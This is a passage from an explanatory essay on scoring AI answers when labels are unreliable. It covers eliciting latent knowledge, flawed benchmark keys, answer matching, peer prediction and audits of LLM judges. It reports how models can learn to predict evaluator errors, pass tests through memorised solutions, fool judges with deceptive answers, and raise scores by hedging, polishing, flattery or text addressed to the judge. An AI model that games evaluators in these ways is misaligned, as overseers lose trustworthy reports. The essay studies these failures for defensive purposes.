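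The person who labels a claim could enter 0.8, say, when they are 80% sure it is true. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* describes a related method, called a proxy scoring rule, which puts a number between 0 and 1 into a proper scoring rule in place of the truth. The adviser still expects her best score from an honest report if that number is right on average given everything she knows. But if she knows that a claim is false and expects a label of 0.8, she expects her best score from reporting 0.8. Fractional labels therefore fail to reward honesty when the adviser knows more than the person who labels the claim, which is often why the council asked her.

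### Training a model to tell the truth or to predict the verdict

During training, an AI model could learn to predict the evaluator's mistakes. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this worry as part of *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. They feared that training might produce a *human simulator*, a model that gives whatever answer a human evaluator would judge true.

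In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this worry as theorems. They call an answer *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is the value that the answering model considers most probable given what it has observed. For example, if a football referee believes a reliable linesman who happens to be wrong, the referee's decision is honest but not truthful. Honesty in this sense only requires the model to give its single best guess, not to say how sure it is.

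With these definitions, rewarding true answers rewards honesty if the evaluator is never wrong. For example, if a referee earns a point each time an infallible video review confirms his decision, he should always give the decision he thinks is most likely to be right. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable model's honest answers are the same as the true answers if its observations determine the truth.

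The result changes if the evaluator makes *learnable mistakes*. Friedl and colleagues say an evaluator makes these when its most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth in at least one training situation, given what the answering model observes. The popular rumor is an example, and so are the lopsided random errors that made "true" the best answer at a belief of 0.2. The reward depends on agreeing with the evaluator, so every model that earns the highest possible reward in such a situation gives the evaluator's most probable verdict and is therefore dishonest there.

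This theorem assumes that the developers and the model divide the world into the same variables, and that the model observes its evidence correctly. It also assumes that the model's answer may affect its reward, but not anything else that the reward depends on. The theorem therefore does not cover cases where a council halts work on the bridge because the adviser sounded doubtful, or where an answer persuades the evaluator to change its verdict. This excludes models that learn to mislead their evaluators, although they make the problem worse.

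The impossibility result in the title applies even when every training label is correct. In one of the paper's examples, a model learns to classify code as correct or incorrect from examples easy enough that the human engineer who labels them is always right. On these examples, a model that reports whether the code is correct gives the same answers, and earns the same reward, as a model that predicts the engineer's verdict. Their answers differ only later, on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

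Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between models that do equally well in training if, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. They conclude that such a method may produce the model that predicts the verdict. Their theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it does not show that dishonest models are likely or how often training would produce one. Real training methods favor some solutions over others, and if developers could show that theirs favors honest models, the theorem would not apply. It also doesn't cover methods that examine the model's internals instead of relying on its answers.

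The problem remains when the model reports a probability, scored by a proper scoring rule, instead of a single best guess. If every training label is correct, a model that reports the probability of the truth and one that reports the probability of the label receive identical scores. If some labels are wrong, a proper scoring rule is more sensitive to the errors than a reward for the best guess. For example, randomly flipping 20% of the labels in each direction leaves the best guess unchanged but moves the probability with the highest expected score from 0.7 to 0.62.

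### Answer keys and tests that reject correct work

Labels are most likely to mislead when the model is better at the task than whoever prepared the reference answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions supplied by experts in each area. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and software tools, solved 49. Its score was initially lower because several more of its answers disagreed with the experts' solutions. When the experts rechecked those solutions, they found subtle errors in them, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution each time.

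A proper score would have penalized Astra heavily for its confidence in those answers. Under the logarithmic score, a report of 0.999 on a correct answer gives a penalty of 0.001 if the key is right and 6.9 if the key is wrong. As models improve, a disagreement also becomes more likely to come from an error in the key. If a key is wrong on 4% of problems and a model is wrong on 2%, independently, about two-thirds of their disagreements come from errors in the key. But rechecking only the disagreements would miss any problem where the model and the key have the same wrong answer.

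Chandra and colleagues also put specific values into the problems so that the answers became numbers. They did this instead of having a language model judge whether an agent's formula was equivalent to the expert's, which would have added another source of error. After the final runs, they still found two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use, so the grading key had to allow for the different choices the agents had made.

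Software tests can be wrong too, even though a program applies them the same way every time. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which a model has to fix a bug and pass hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions for 59.4% of them.

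In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, which wasn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three. OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% of audited problems that were flawed is not an estimate for the whole set. But the flawed problems in the audit alone make up about 16% of the 500.

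A programmer who is 95% sure that her fix works, but sees only a 10% chance that it uses the function name the tests require, should report a probability of about 0.1 that it will pass. Some models saw the published solutions in training, so they can predict when the tests will reject a working fix. In one problem, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that was missing from the description. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had added this parameter. OpenAI found evidence that models which had seen the problems in training were more likely to meet unstated requirements like this one and pass, so the label partly depended on what a model had memorized.

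Forecasts need labels for how events turned out, and language models now supply these too. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about future events and look up the answers several months later. Three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro researched each question, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion when they disagreed. A human expert checked a random sample of 100 results and found four errors. The agents gave the wrong answer to two questions, one in each direction. They answered two others that they should have annulled because the permitted sources lacked the necessary data. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

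Random errors of this size would hardly affect the best report, but at least one kind of error looks predictable. The Gemini agents would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions, and Bosse and colleagues explain that the agents tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source. A forecaster who knew this would do best to predict the answer that the snippets will give. Using more copies of the same agent offers limited protection, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. The two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the agent with different instructions on 100 to 102.

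The expert's sample is also too small for the correction formula. With one wrong answer in each direction, it gives only very rough estimates of e0 and e1, and no information about how they vary between topics. Careful checking took 13 minutes per question, so checking a separate sample of 100 questions for each of ten topics would take more than 200 hours.

### When a model decides whether an answer matches the outcome

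So far, the claim has been fixed before the adviser answers, and her words could not affect its label. But if the council asks an open-ended question, such as which firm will supply the steel for the bridge, the adviser writes a name, and somebody has to decide whether it refers to the firm that eventually gets the contract. A language model can do this with a method called *answer matching*. It reads the question, the adviser's answer and the actual outcome, and decides whether the answer and the outcome mean the same thing.

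Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used answer matching to train a forecasting model on about 50,000 questions generated from news articles, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. The model gives one short answer and the probability, r, that it is right. A version of the Brier score then pays 1 − (1 − r)² if the matching model accepts the answer and −r² if it does not. If the forecaster expects the matching model to accept its answer with probability m, its expected score is

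m² − (r − m)²

The best probability to report is therefore m, and the best answer is the one with the highest m. The forecast is now about whether the matching model accepts the answer, rather than whether the firm supplies the steel.

Suppose the adviser gives a firm called Alder a probability of 0.5 and its rival Birch 0.3. With a perfect matching model, she should write "Alder, 50%", for an expected score of 0.25. If the matching model would also accept "Alder or Birch" when either firm wins, she should write that with 80%, for an expected score of 0.64. The council would then learn less about which firm she favors. A matching model that is too strict can be just as harmful. If Alder has recently changed its name and the matching model recognizes the old name only half the time, then m is 0.25 for "Alder" and 0.3 for "Birch", so she should name Birch even though she thinks Alder is more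 likely to win.

Chandak and colleagues found that the Brier score alone rewarded guesses on hard questions very little. An answer with a 10% chance of acceptance has an expected score of only 0.01, and the model wrote "Unknown" and reported a probability near zero in about 40% of its answers. They added one point for every accepted answer, which raises the expected reward for such a guess to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point does not depend on r, so m is still the best probability to report. But it also increases the reward for wording that the matching model accepts too easily.

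The researchers used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, for matching during training and Llama-4-Scout for the final evaluation, which should reveal tricks that work only on the first model. To measure the matching models' errors, they graded answers to 207 questions by hand, from both the original forecasting model and the trained one. The two matching models gave the same grade about 97% of the time, and their grades matched the researchers' in over 95% of cases.

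Whether that is accurate enough depends on whether the errors are mostly wrong answers accepted or right answers rejected. The trained model answered about a third of the final test questions correctly. If 5% of the grades were wrong and every error was a wrong answer accepted, about 15% of the accepted answers would be wrong. Chandak and colleagues do not say how many errors were of each kind. The recorded outcomes can also be wrong, because a language model extracted them from the articles. A larger model given the source article matched the recorded outcome on 95% of the training questions.

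There is more evidence about matching on exam questions. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested language models as graders and measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On difficult mathematics problems, where a rule-based program supplied the correct grades, DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 when it had the reference answer and 0.72 when it had to judge correctness without it. Even a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference answer. On science and general-knowledge questions, the better matching models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

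When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged answers to these questions without a reference answer, over 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers. If such a judge supplies the labels used for scoring, most of the label errors will mark wrong answers as correct, as in the last column of the table of best reports, and the scoring will encourage overconfidence.

These results come from favorable conditions. The researchers kept only questions that were specific enough to have a single correct answer, which removed more than half of the original set. They also did not test whether a model could exploit the matching model by giving vague answers or several answers at once. "Alder or Birch" is an example of this strategy, and a proper score gives the answering model an incentive to use it.

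The council can avoid matching by listing the possible outcomes in advance and asking for a probability for each. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a system for training and testing AI forecasters, the forecasters divide their probability among the listed outcomes, and a program checks for an exact match with the result. This method fails when the real outcome isn't on the list. Chandak and colleagues chose open-ended questions because the most important events are often ones that nobody thought to list.

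If the council wants open answers, it can at least have the scorer list, before the contract is awarded, the firms each answer covers. The adviser could then object that "Alder" should include the renamed company, and the council would see that "Alder or Birch" covers two firms.

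## Scoring an answer against another answer

Some questions never get a label. If the council asks its adviser whether the foundations of its old bridge are sound, it may be decades before anyone finds out. The council can still send a second engineer to inspect them, keep the two from conferring, and pay the adviser according to how well her report helps predict his. Economists call this *peer prediction*. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the original method in 2005.

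In an invented example, the council expects an engineer to write "sound" about a bridge with probability 0.8. That probability rises to 0.85 if a colleague has written "sound" about the same bridge and falls to 0.6 if the colleague has written "faulty". The council uses the adviser's report to choose between the 0.85 and 0.6 forecasts. When the second report arrives, the council gives the chosen forecast a logarithmic score and subtracts what the 0.8 forecast would have scored. In this example, the adviser has found a fault and shares the council's probabilities.

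| Her report | Payment if he writes "sound" | Payment if he writes "faulty" | Her expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "faulty" | −0.29 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| "sound" | 0.06 | −0.29 | −0.08 |

She thinks the second engineer will probably write "sound", but she still does best by reporting the fault. Paying her for agreement would have given her a reason to write "sound" too.

This works only if the second engineer reports honestly. Honest reporting is an *equilibrium*, meaning neither engineer gains by changing only their own strategy, but other equilibria can exist. If both engineers always write "faulty" without visiting the bridge, each earns 0.69 every time, while honest engineers earn about 0.03 on average. The council can stop this by updating its forecasts, because once it expects "faulty" every time, the payment falls to zero.

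### Probabilities for whole reports

Engineers write pages, not single words, and no council could estimate the probability of every possible second report given every possible first one. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, proposed that a language model supply these probabilities. A language model gives a probability for each next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying these along the second report gives the probability of the whole text. Let x be the adviser's report, y the second engineer's, q(y|x) the probability of y when the prompt contains x, and q(y) the probability when it does not. Her score is

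log q(y|x) − log q(y)

In this method, the outcomes in the probability space are all the texts the second engineer might have written. The method doesn't require a list of claims or a way to interpret "probably".

To find her expected score, let p stand for the actual probabilities of the two reports. Then

log q(y|x) = log p(y|x) − log [p(y|x)/q(y|x)]

and the same identity holds without x. Subtracting one from the other and averaging over pairs of reports gives

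expected score = I − L + C

- I is the average of log [p(y|x)/p(y)], the *mutual information* of the two reports. It measures how much one report reveals about the other, in units called nats if the logarithm is natural.
- L is the average of log [p(y|x)/q(y|x)], the scoring model's average error in predicting y from x. It is never negative, because the logarithmic score is proper.
- C is the average of log [p(y)/q(y)], the error in predicting y without x. The adviser cannot affect it.

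The adviser can therefore raise her score by revealing more about the second report or by making her own report easier for this scoring model to use. Suppose she describes the fault in a private shorthand that the scoring model cannot interpret. The model keeps its forecast at 0.8, and she scores 0. Rewriting the report in plain English raises her expected score to 0.10, although it adds no information.

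The two versions are equally informative when measured by mutual information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes the same point with encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but are useless to anyone who cannot decrypt them. Computation can create usable information for a reader with limited abilities. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) adds that usable information can be negative for a single text, when a model would have predicted better by ignoring it.

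Plain English helps the council too, but other rewrites help only the scoring model. Although the adviser cannot change C, its size determines how much she can earn without inspecting anything. If the scoring model starts from 0.5 instead of 0.8, an adviser who has never seen the bridge can write "engineers call most bridges of this type sound", move the forecast to 0.8 and expect to earn 0.19. That is about seven times what an honest inspection earned when the starting forecast was accurate. Most of the predictable content in real reports is vocabulary, headings and tone, so an adviser could earn more by revealing how the second engineer writes than by revealing what he found.

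### What the guarantee requires

The adviser cannot increase I by rewriting her honest report. The *data-processing inequality* states that if someone makes a new text x′ from x, with no other access to y, the mutual information of x′ and y is at most that of x and y. Deleting sentences, reversing her verdict or adding noise therefore cannot give the scoring model more information about the second report than her honest report does.

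Lu and colleagues (2024) use this to bound how much an adviser can gain by being dishonest. They assume that for every honest report, the scoring model's error in predicting the other honest report is at most ε. An honest adviser's expected score is then at least I − ε + C. Any dishonest report has mutual information of at most I and an error of at least zero, so its expected score is at most I + C. If the second engineer works hard and reports honestly, the adviser can therefore gain at most ε by deviating. This holds however badly the scoring model interprets dishonest reports, because those errors only lower the dishonest adviser's score.

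The same paper also models effort, assuming that a careful inspection reveals everything a glance does and more. If the careful inspection costs £300 more than the glance and adds 0.03 nats of information about the second report, the council must pay at least £10,000 per nat to make the extra effort worthwhile. At that rate, a prediction error of 0.01 nats could make a deviation worth up to £100.

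A variant of the method puts a *synopsis*, such as a paper's abstract, into both prompts, so that repeating what the abstract already reveals adds little to the respondent's score. To keep writing style from affecting the score, Lu and colleagues also have a language model rewrite both reviews in a standard format before computing probabilities. For models that do not disclose token probabilities, they split the second review into judgments and ask GPT-4 to rate, from −3 to 3, how strongly the first review supports each one. They acknowledge that the sum of these ratings is not in general an accurate estimate of the probability.

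### From paying respondents to ranking them

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) uses the same score to evaluate language models. Its method, GEM, averages log q(y|x) − log q(y) over many tasks. The reference answers must be informative about the task but need not be especially good. If one candidate's answers are a noisier version of another's, and the scoring model's error is at most ε, the noisier candidate cannot score more than ε higher in the long run.

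As printed, this proposition measures the error in the wrong direction, averaging over the texts the scoring model predicts instead of the texts people write. A scoring model that gave probability 0 to a report with a 1% chance of appearing would have an error of only 0.01 by that measure, but its expected logarithmic score would be minus infinity. This is probably a slip, since the 2024 paper on eliciting text evaluations uses the correct direction.

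The choice of synopsis can change which reviewers score highest. When Xu and colleagues scored reviews of conference papers, several large models beat the average human reviewer, even with the abstract as the synopsis. When they added a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, the human reviewers scored highest. Much of the models' earlier score may have come from repeating what the authors had already stated.

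Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, avoid token probabilities altogether. They show a language model two answers and ask whether they seem to come from the same source. Some pairs do, and others are shuffled. The score is

(share of real pairs accepted) + (share of shuffled pairs rejected) − 1

A model that cannot tell real pairs from shuffled ones scores 0. With honest engineers in the bridge example, a model can accept a pair whenever the two verdicts agree. They agree in 76% of real pairs and 68% of shuffled ones, so the score is 0.76 + 0.32 − 1 = 0.08. No strategy scores higher, because 0.08 is the *total variation distance* between real and shuffled pairs, a measure of how far apart their probabilities are. The data-processing inequality also holds for this measure, and a model that judges pairs poorly can only underestimate it on average.

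The question "same source?" rewards any shared detail. An adviser could copy the bridge's serial number and the date on its plaque into her report, and if the second engineer mentioned them too, the model would easily match the two reports. The inequality does not rule this out, because she is adding text about the source rather than only altering what she would have said. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover such padding and that they did not test respondents who optimize for overlap.

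### How much a manipulation can gain

Xu and colleagues (2026) treat all these methods as versions of one design and give a bound that applies to each. Suppose the expected score is within e of the true mutual information, both for the honest text and for every manipulation considered. A manipulated text then has an expected score of at most its own mutual information plus e. By the data-processing inequality, its mutual information is no more than the honest text's, which is at most the honest text's expected score plus e. No manipulation can therefore raise the expected score by more than 2e.

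For example, suppose e is 0.10 and the honest report shares 0.50 nats with the second one. The scoring model might underestimate the honest report at 0.41. A rewrite that loses 0.05 nats has a true value of 0.45, but the scoring model might overestimate it at 0.54, so the adviser would score 0.13 higher by saying less. Only a manipulation that removes more than 0.20 nats is certain to lower her score.

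The factor of two matters for scores that can overestimate a text, such as the sum of GPT-4's marks. For true logarithmic scores, the earlier argument gives the tighter bound of ε and requires accuracy only on honest reports. An auditor should therefore check whether the numbers in the score are probabilities that sum to 1 over all possible texts.

Either way, the error is very hard to measure. Suppose the scoring model's average penalty for predicting the second engineer's report is 400 nats. The error is 1 nat if such reports are so varied that even a perfect predictor would have an average penalty of 399, but 100 nats if a perfect predictor's would be 300. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs a lower limit on how unpredictable the reports are. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that without assumptions about the distribution, no reliable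 lower limit of this kind can grow faster than the logarithm of the sample size. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7, so a thousand pairs of reports would be far too few.

Small errors also add up. An error of 0.01 nats per token becomes 3 nats over a 300-token report, about a hundred times the information in the engineers' one-word verdicts.

The same obstacle led Robertson and Koyejo to choose total variation. With 1,000 pairs, a method that uses only the pattern of repeated texts can rarely certify more than about 17.5 nats of mutual information, and certifying 35 would take over six million pairs. Total variation never exceeds 1, and the limit on what such a method can certify with 1,000 pairs is already almost 1. This makes large scores easier to certify, but it does not show that the language model judges manipulated pairs well.

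The 2e bound also requires the error to be small for every manipulation at once. Xu and colleagues warn that manipulated texts may be unlike anything the scoring model handles well. Training would tend to push the answering model toward the texts with the largest error, which a random sample of ordinary answers would miss.

### Weak models scoring stronger ones

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several participants answer the same question. For every ordered pair of participants, a scoring model, which the paper calls an expert, predicts one participant's answer y with and without seeing the other's answer x. The participant who gave x earns log q(y|x) − log q(y), where q is the probability the expert assigns. The prompt also includes three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so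 that the expert can infer how each of them tends to write.

Their first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same *prior*, meaning the joint probabilities of everyone's honest answers. Under this assumption, it is an equilibrium for everyone to answer honestly, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff. The claim about payoffs requires experts to adjust their probabilities to the strategies that participants actually use. If those probabilities stay fixed, as in the example of engineers who always write "faulty", a dishonest equilibrium can have a much higher payoff.

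Since different models have different training data, a shared prior is unrealistic. The second theorem lets the priors vary, provided that participants and experts are random draws from the same population. Honesty is then within ε of the best strategy, with probability 1 − δ, if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

(16K/ε) · log(K/ε + A/δ)

Here A is the number of possible answers, and K limits how strongly one answer can bear on another and how far the priors can disagree. With K = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires nearly 1,500 participants and as many experts for a question with four options. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, the number is about 1.6 million. Smaller groups may still work, but the theorem does not explain the success of experiments with four participants and one expert.

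The training experiment used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, all converted to a free-form answer format. Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. The expert had only 135 million parameters, and the reward did not use the correct answers. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on grades from a direct judge with 7 billion parameters.

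The researchers compared honest models with copies they had told to give false but convincing answers. Direct judges did worse than chance at telling them apart when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The researchers saw the same trend with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback.

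Their explanation is that a weak expert cannot work out the answer alone, so it depends heavily on the clue. An honest clue then helps a great deal and a false one does a lot of damage. A strong expert can already predict much of the target's answer, which leaves the clue less to add. The paper's correlations between scores and the correctness of individual answers fit this account up to a point:

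| Size of scoring model, in parameters | Peer prediction | Direct judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, so the signs and the trend matter more than the sizes. With the largest expert, the correlation was negative, meaning that wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The explanation accounts for a correlation that shrinks toward zero, but not for a negative one. Weak experts also did not always work best. In a separate comparison of honest and deceptive copies, an expert about five times larger than the participants had the highest success rate, 81%.

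The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across mathematics topics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues sensibly suggest choosing the expert by testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers, but this leaves someone who cannot check any answers with no safe way to choose.

### When respondents agree on something other than the truth

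Two engineers trained at the same college may overlook the same kind of fault. Peer prediction gives them no reason to look for it, and an adviser who does find it may have a reason to hide it. In the opening example, the adviser expected the second engineer to write "sound" with probability 0.6. If she knows that most engineers miss this fault, she might raise that probability to 0.9. The council's forecasts have not changed, so she now expects a score of −0.19 for "faulty" and 0.03 for "sound". Once the probability passes 0.74, she expects to score higher by writing "sound", even though she found the fault. This happens because she knows about a shared mistake that the scoring model's probabilities do not reflect, which violates the assumption of a shared prior.

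Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions with three wrong options, where two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time if they chose at random. The models agreed substantially more often than that, especially if they were accurate or came from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

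Using models from different companies may not be enough. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident errors on difficult science questions. The evidence is weak because it comes from only 46 questions.

One reply is that peer prediction rewards an answer for helping to predict another answer, even if the two differ. Qiu and colleagues argue that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so a correct answer can help to predict a mistaken one. They also repeated their tests with participants from different model families, and separately with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and the advantage of weak experts remained. These results are good evidence that the method doesn't merely measure similarity to an honest majority.

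The experiment with deceptive participants is weaker evidence about shared misconceptions, because models that invent falsehoods independently will often choose different ones, whereas a common misconception leads them to the same one. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

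Another reply is to ask respondents what they expect others to say. Lu and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes because Philadelphia is the state's most famous city. People who know the capital is Harrisburg tend to expect the majority to be wrong, while those who say Philadelphia expect others to agree. "No" is therefore more common than the group predicts, so the "surprisingly popular" method selects it. The method needs an informed minority, which may often exist. On 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, for example, at least one model was right.

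Some designs make shared errors worse. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), several models judge an answer and earn rewards for agreeing with one another. Over repeated rounds, without further training, the method shifts the answering model's choice of responses toward the majority's judgment. If most judges share a misconception, the responses will shift toward it too.

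Standard formats and synopses can remove agreement on style or obvious facts, but they miss any source of agreement the designer didn't anticipate. Xu and colleagues (2024) require references that contain original information from people, because their method might unfairly give GPT-4o the highest score if every reference review came from GPT-4o. Likewise, the council's second engineer has to inspect the bridge himself. If both engineers ask the same language model to write their reports, each report will predict the other very well, whatever the state of the foundations.

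## Testing whether the score rises without better information

The bounds on manipulation depend on how far the scoring model's probabilities are from the true ones, which an auditor can rarely measure. But she can test whether the score behaves as the bounds are supposed to guarantee. If the council's score works, deleting half of an engineer's report should lower the score, and adding empty sentences should not raise it.

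### How the audit works

The auditor scores real answers, then makes a changed copy of each one, scores the copies in the same way, and compares each copy's score with the original's. Some changes are *degradations*, which remove information, so the average score should fall. The others are *manipulations*, which should not raise it. She needs both kinds because a program that gave every answer the same mark would pass all the manipulation tests, and one that counted words would penalize deletions but reward padding.

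Xu and colleagues ran this audit in their 2026 study on seven datasets: three of reviews (one from a machine-learning conference and two from students), two of summaries and two of answers to questions. They used six degradations:

- replacing the answer with one from a different task
- deleting every other sentence
- deleting every other sentence and having a language model fill the gaps from what remained
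- having Claude Haiku 4.5 write a new answer from thin context, such as a paper's abstract or the opening of a news story
- compressing the answer to about a tenth of its length
- reversing the verdict while keeping the structure and vocabulary

The six manipulations were rephrasing the answer, adding empty filler, making the tone more favorable, making it less favorable, hedging every claim, and stating every claim in its strongest form. Another manipulation is adding text addressed to the judge, which raised grades in Wu and Hartline's tests.

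Not every change suits every dataset, which left 37 degradation tests and 30 manipulation tests for each scoring method. The researchers used a paired t-test to check whether the average change in score was larger than chance would explain. A method failed a degradation test if its average score did not fall significantly, and a manipulation test if its average score rose significantly. The researchers also expressed each change in score in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.25 standard deviations moves an answer from the middle of the ranking to about the 60th percentile.

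### Why agreement with human grades is not enough

Developers usually check a score by comparing it with human grades. Four of the seven datasets had human ratings, and the table gives the average rank correlation over those four, along with the failures in the audit. The last three methods estimate how much information an answer shares with a reference answer.

| Scoring method | Average correlation with human ratings | Degradation tests failed, of 37 | Manipulation tests failed, of 30 |
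|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge, GPT-5-mini | 0.48 | 5 | 19 |
| Direct judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.47 | 4 | 18 |
| Direct judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 | 5 | 20 |
| Direct judge, GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 10 | 26 |
| GEM | 0.30 | 5 | 7 |
| Total variation, full report | 0.14 | 15 | 0 |
| Total variation, statement by statement | 0.28 | 3 | 0 |

A council that looked only at agreement with people would choose a direct judge. The degradation tests would not change that choice, because three of the four judges did about as well on them as the best alternatives. Only the manipulation tests show that a direct judge's score can rise without better information.

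Agreement can be high even when a score is easy to exploit, because agreement is measured on answers that people have already written. Suppose a judge's grade is the sum of how informative an answer is and how polished it is. Among existing answers, informativeness has a standard deviation of 1 point and polish 0.5, and the two are unrelated. The grades then correlate at 0.89 with informativeness. But anyone can have a language model polish an answer in seconds. If that adds 1.5 points to an answer of average polish, the answer can be 1.5 points less informative than average and still get an average grade.

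### What the direct judges rewarded

Adding up the results of all four judges for each manipulation shows which changes paid.

| Change to the answer | Tests in which the judges' scores rose significantly |
|---|---|
| Hedge every claim | 20 of 20 |
| State every claim in its strongest form | 19 of 20 |
| Rephrase | 22 of 28 |
| Make the tone more favorable | 8 of 12 |
| Make the tone less favorable | 7 of 12 |
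| Add empty filler | 7 of 28 |

Confidence alone cannot explain these results, since hedging and exaggeration both raised scores almost every time. In the reviews from Wu and Hartline's classes, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, scores rose by 0.16 standard deviations after hedging, 0.14 after exaggeration and 0.14 after simple rephrasing. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, all three changes raised scores by 0.13. Scores probably rose because a language model polishes a student's text when it rewrites it, whichever of these changes it is asked to make.

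An adviser who faces such a judge can therefore gain much more by having a language model rewrite her report than by changing the probability she states. If she believes the bridge has a 0.7 chance of opening on time, a polished "may possibly open" and a polished "will certainly open" can both score higher than her own honest sentence. On one set of general questions, all four judges' scores rose more after hedging (by 0.30 to 0.79) than after exaggeration (by 0.18 to 0.62), so a fluent answer that commits to nothing would score best there.

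Even without the rephrasing tests, the judges failed 61 of the remaining 92 tests. A higher score after rephrasing is arguably justified, because clear writing helps the council too.

The tone that scores highest depends on the judge and the dataset. A more favorable tone raised GPT-4o mini's scores by between 1.09 and 1.74 standard deviations on the three sets of reviews, so an adviser would score higher by praising the bridge, whatever she found. But on the reviews from Wu and Hartline's classes, a more favorable tone lowered the scores from the two Claude judges, and a less favorable tone raised the scores from all four judges, perhaps because the instructors there wrote mostly about faults. An adviser in that position would score higher by finding fault with the bridge, even if it was sound.

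Length affected the scores least. Three of the seven score increases after adding filler came from GPT-4o mini, and on one set of summaries the filler lowered the Claude judges' scores by 0.37 and 0.52. But the filler was the same few empty sentences each time, so the tests don't show how the judges would treat an answer lengthened with plausible detail.

### Hedged answers to short questions

In an older study, hedging had the opposite effect. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took 2,000 short answers to factual questions and added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that". Five language models, given the reference answers, then judged whether each answer was correct. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers when they were plain and only 73.7% when they were hedged. Llama 3 8B's rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception,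 accepting slightly more when they were hedged. In a smaller test with 100 answers, people judged plain answers with 87.3% accuracy and hedged ones with 87.0%.

A proper score also gives a hedged correct answer less than a flat one. In exchange, it gives a hedged wrong answer more. GPT-4o's verdicts offered nothing in exchange, because it accepted 17.9% of plain wrong answers and 11.4% of hedged ones. If the adviser's answer has probability p of being right, her chance of acceptance is

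plain: 0.927p + 0.179(1 − p)
hedged: 0.737p + 0.114(1 − p)

The plain version is better for every value of p. At p = 0.5, it has a 55% chance of acceptance, compared with 43% for the hedged version. Under the Brier score, if the scoring model assigned a probability of 1 to the plain answer and 0.7 to the hedged one, hedging would give a better expected score whenever p was below 0.85.

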